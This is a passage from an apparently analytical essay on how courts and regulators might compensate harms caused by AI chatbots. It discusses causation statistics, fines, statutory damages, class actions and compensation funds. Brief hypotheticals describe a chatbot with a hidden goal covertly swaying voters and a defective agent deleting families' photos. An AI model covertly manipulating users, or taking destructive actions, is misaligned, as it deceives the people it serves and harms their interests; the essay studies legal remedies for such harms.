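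The rule can also make companies pay too much. With a relative risk of 2.5, the product would account for 90 of the 150 illnesses, so the probability that it caused any one claimant's illness would be 60%. All 150 could win, including the 60 who would have become ill anyway.

In practice, judges also have medical records and transcripts. Good individual evidence of this kind narrows the gap between who was harmed and who wins, but doesn't remove it. Suppose 40 of the 150 claimants had been well before they used the chatbot and recovered soon after they stopped, and experts put the probability that it made each of them ill at 75%. That accounts for 30 of the 50 illnesses the chatbot caused. The remaining 20 are among the other 110 claimants, which gives each of them a probability of about 18%. The 40 would win, including about 10 the chatbot hadn't harmed, and the other 110 would lose, including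 about 20 it had made ill.

The same statistics can be more useful for proving carelessness. American judges sometimes use the Hand formula (after Judge Learned Hand), under which a defendant was careless if a precaution would have cost less than the loss it could be expected to prevent. *Operational Agency* (2026) argues that an AI system's internal risk assessments can supply the probabilities and losses for this formula. If a 400,000-euro safeguard would have prevented half of the 50 illnesses, it would have avoided 825,000 euros of harm, and a company that knew this would struggle to justify leaving it out.

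A claimant first has to obtain the assessment. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), harm is hard to trace to particular design choices partly because the public lacks full information about companies' risk management.

### What one side counts and the other does not

If a chatbot with a hidden goal persuades 1% of a million voters, or 10,000 people, to switch from one candidate to the other, the gap between the candidates changes by 20,000 votes, which could decide a close election. Each person who switched is in the same position as the user in the changed opinion case. The losing candidate has suffered the most obvious setback, but would have to prove that the chatbot changed the result, and tort law does not obviously protect an interest in winning an election.

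Small effects can add up in this way, as Akbulut and colleagues feared, and Knox and colleagues describe a slower version. If people spend more of their time with AI companions, they may influence one another less. Society's values could then stop changing, or whoever controls the companions could steer many people at once. It is hard to say who would be worse off, so no one would be an obvious claimant. The attorneys general who sued OpenAI in October come closest to representing the public here, since Bernard and Hendrix report that the complaints also mention harm to critical thinking.

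Courts, however, compensate losses far too small to count under a company's catastrophe framework. Under the EU's product directive, one family can claim 600 euros for recovering photos that a defective agent deleted. If a faulty update did this to a million European families, their claims would total 600 million euros, or about $690 million at 1.15 dollars to the euro. That total is still below the $1 billion in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework and a small fraction of the hundreds of billions in its Preparedness Framework. A catastrophe framework can reasonably leave out family photos, but a company that tested only against its catastrophe thresholds could release an agent that left the company owing money to a million households.

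### Proposals to close the gaps

Much recent reform has concerned evidence. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) describes the EU's new product rules and its abandoned AI Liability Directive as responses to the structural disadvantage that people harmed by AI face in proving their claims. Easier proof would help some of the 150 ill users but not the voters, who have no recognised damage to prove.

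**Fines.** A regulator can fine a company without identifying a victim, so fines suit risks and diffuse harm. It can also fine a company for unsafe testing before anybody is hurt. Iowa's lawsuit, for example, includes a separate claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents, according to Bernard and Hendrix. In the example of the 150 users, a fine of 1.65 million euros would give the company the same reason to be careful as paying for the 50 illnesses. The main objection is that the money goes to the state, so the ill users would get nothing. Fines also work only if a regulator notices the problem and has the staff to pursue it.

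Legislatures can set minimum **statutory damages** so that claimants don't have to put a value on their harm. The California Legislature's *California SB 243* (2025), a law on companion chatbots, sets a minimum of $1,000 per violation. But section 22605 lets only a person who has suffered "injury in fact" sue, so the law helps more with valuing harm than with recognising it. Companies object that such sums can bear little relation to the harm. If a court treated each of 100 conversations as a separate violation, one mildly upset user could claim $100,000.

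The GDPR, by contrast, sets no threshold of seriousness. Arpalı (2026), in *Judicial Uncertainties and Current Issues in the Compensation of Non Material Damages*, warns that this could lead to automatic compensation for ordinary inconvenience, and proposes a two-step standard for proving fear and loss of control. Such a standard would keep out some invented claims but make small genuine ones more expensive to bring.

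**Collective actions.** Claims too small for a lawyer to take individually can be worth bringing together. In the same week as the state lawsuits, a mother and her two children filed a proposed class action in a federal court in California over OpenAI's collection of children's data. The EU directive (Council of the EU, 2024) allows someone to claim on behalf of several injured people and leaves national systems of group litigation in place. Under its recital 30, a court can find a product defective because it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. If courts treated a chatbot version as a production series, one successful claimant could prove the defect for all its users.

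The main objection is that people in a group have different illnesses and histories. Differences between claimants were also the difficulty in *Lloyd v Google*. Joining 150 claims doesn't help if the judge still examines them one by one and finds a probability of 33% in each.

**Liability for risk.** Courts could instead award each claimant a share of their loss equal to the probability that the product caused it. The company would pay the 150 users 11,000 euros each, or 1.65 million euros in total, which equals the loss it caused. But 100 people would receive money for illnesses the product did not cause, and the 50 people it harmed would recover a third of their losses.

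English judges have been reluctant to award damages in proportion to the risk a defendant created. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a doctor's carelessness had reduced a cancer patient's chance of survival from 42% to 25%, and the House of Lords refused by three to two to compensate him for the lost chance. A year later, in *Barker v Corus* (2006), the Lords did make employers who had exposed workers to asbestos pay in proportion to the risk each had created. Parliament reversed this for mesothelioma within months, because victims whose other employers had disappeared would have received only part of their compensation. For chatbots there is also a practical obstacle, because nobody has measured the relative risk needed to calculate the shares.

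A bolder version would compensate people for being put at risk, whether or not they became ill. The million users in the example would share 1.65 million euros, and the 1.65 euros each received would barely cover the cost of sending it. *Rothwell* also rules out such claims in England.

**Insurance and funds.** An award is worthless if the company cannot pay it, and Character.AI is already in bankruptcy proceedings, according to Moen. *Acting with AI* (2026) suggests that strict liability, compulsory insurance or no-fault funds could fill such gaps. Article 8 of the EU directive lets governments use compensation schemes where the liable companies are insolvent or nobody can be held liable, preferably without public money. The usual objection is that careful companies would pay for careless ones unless the scheme charged each company according to its risk. Safety evaluations could help to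 set those charges. A scheme under article 8 pays only for the types of damage that the directive lists, so the user in the savings case would still receive nothing.
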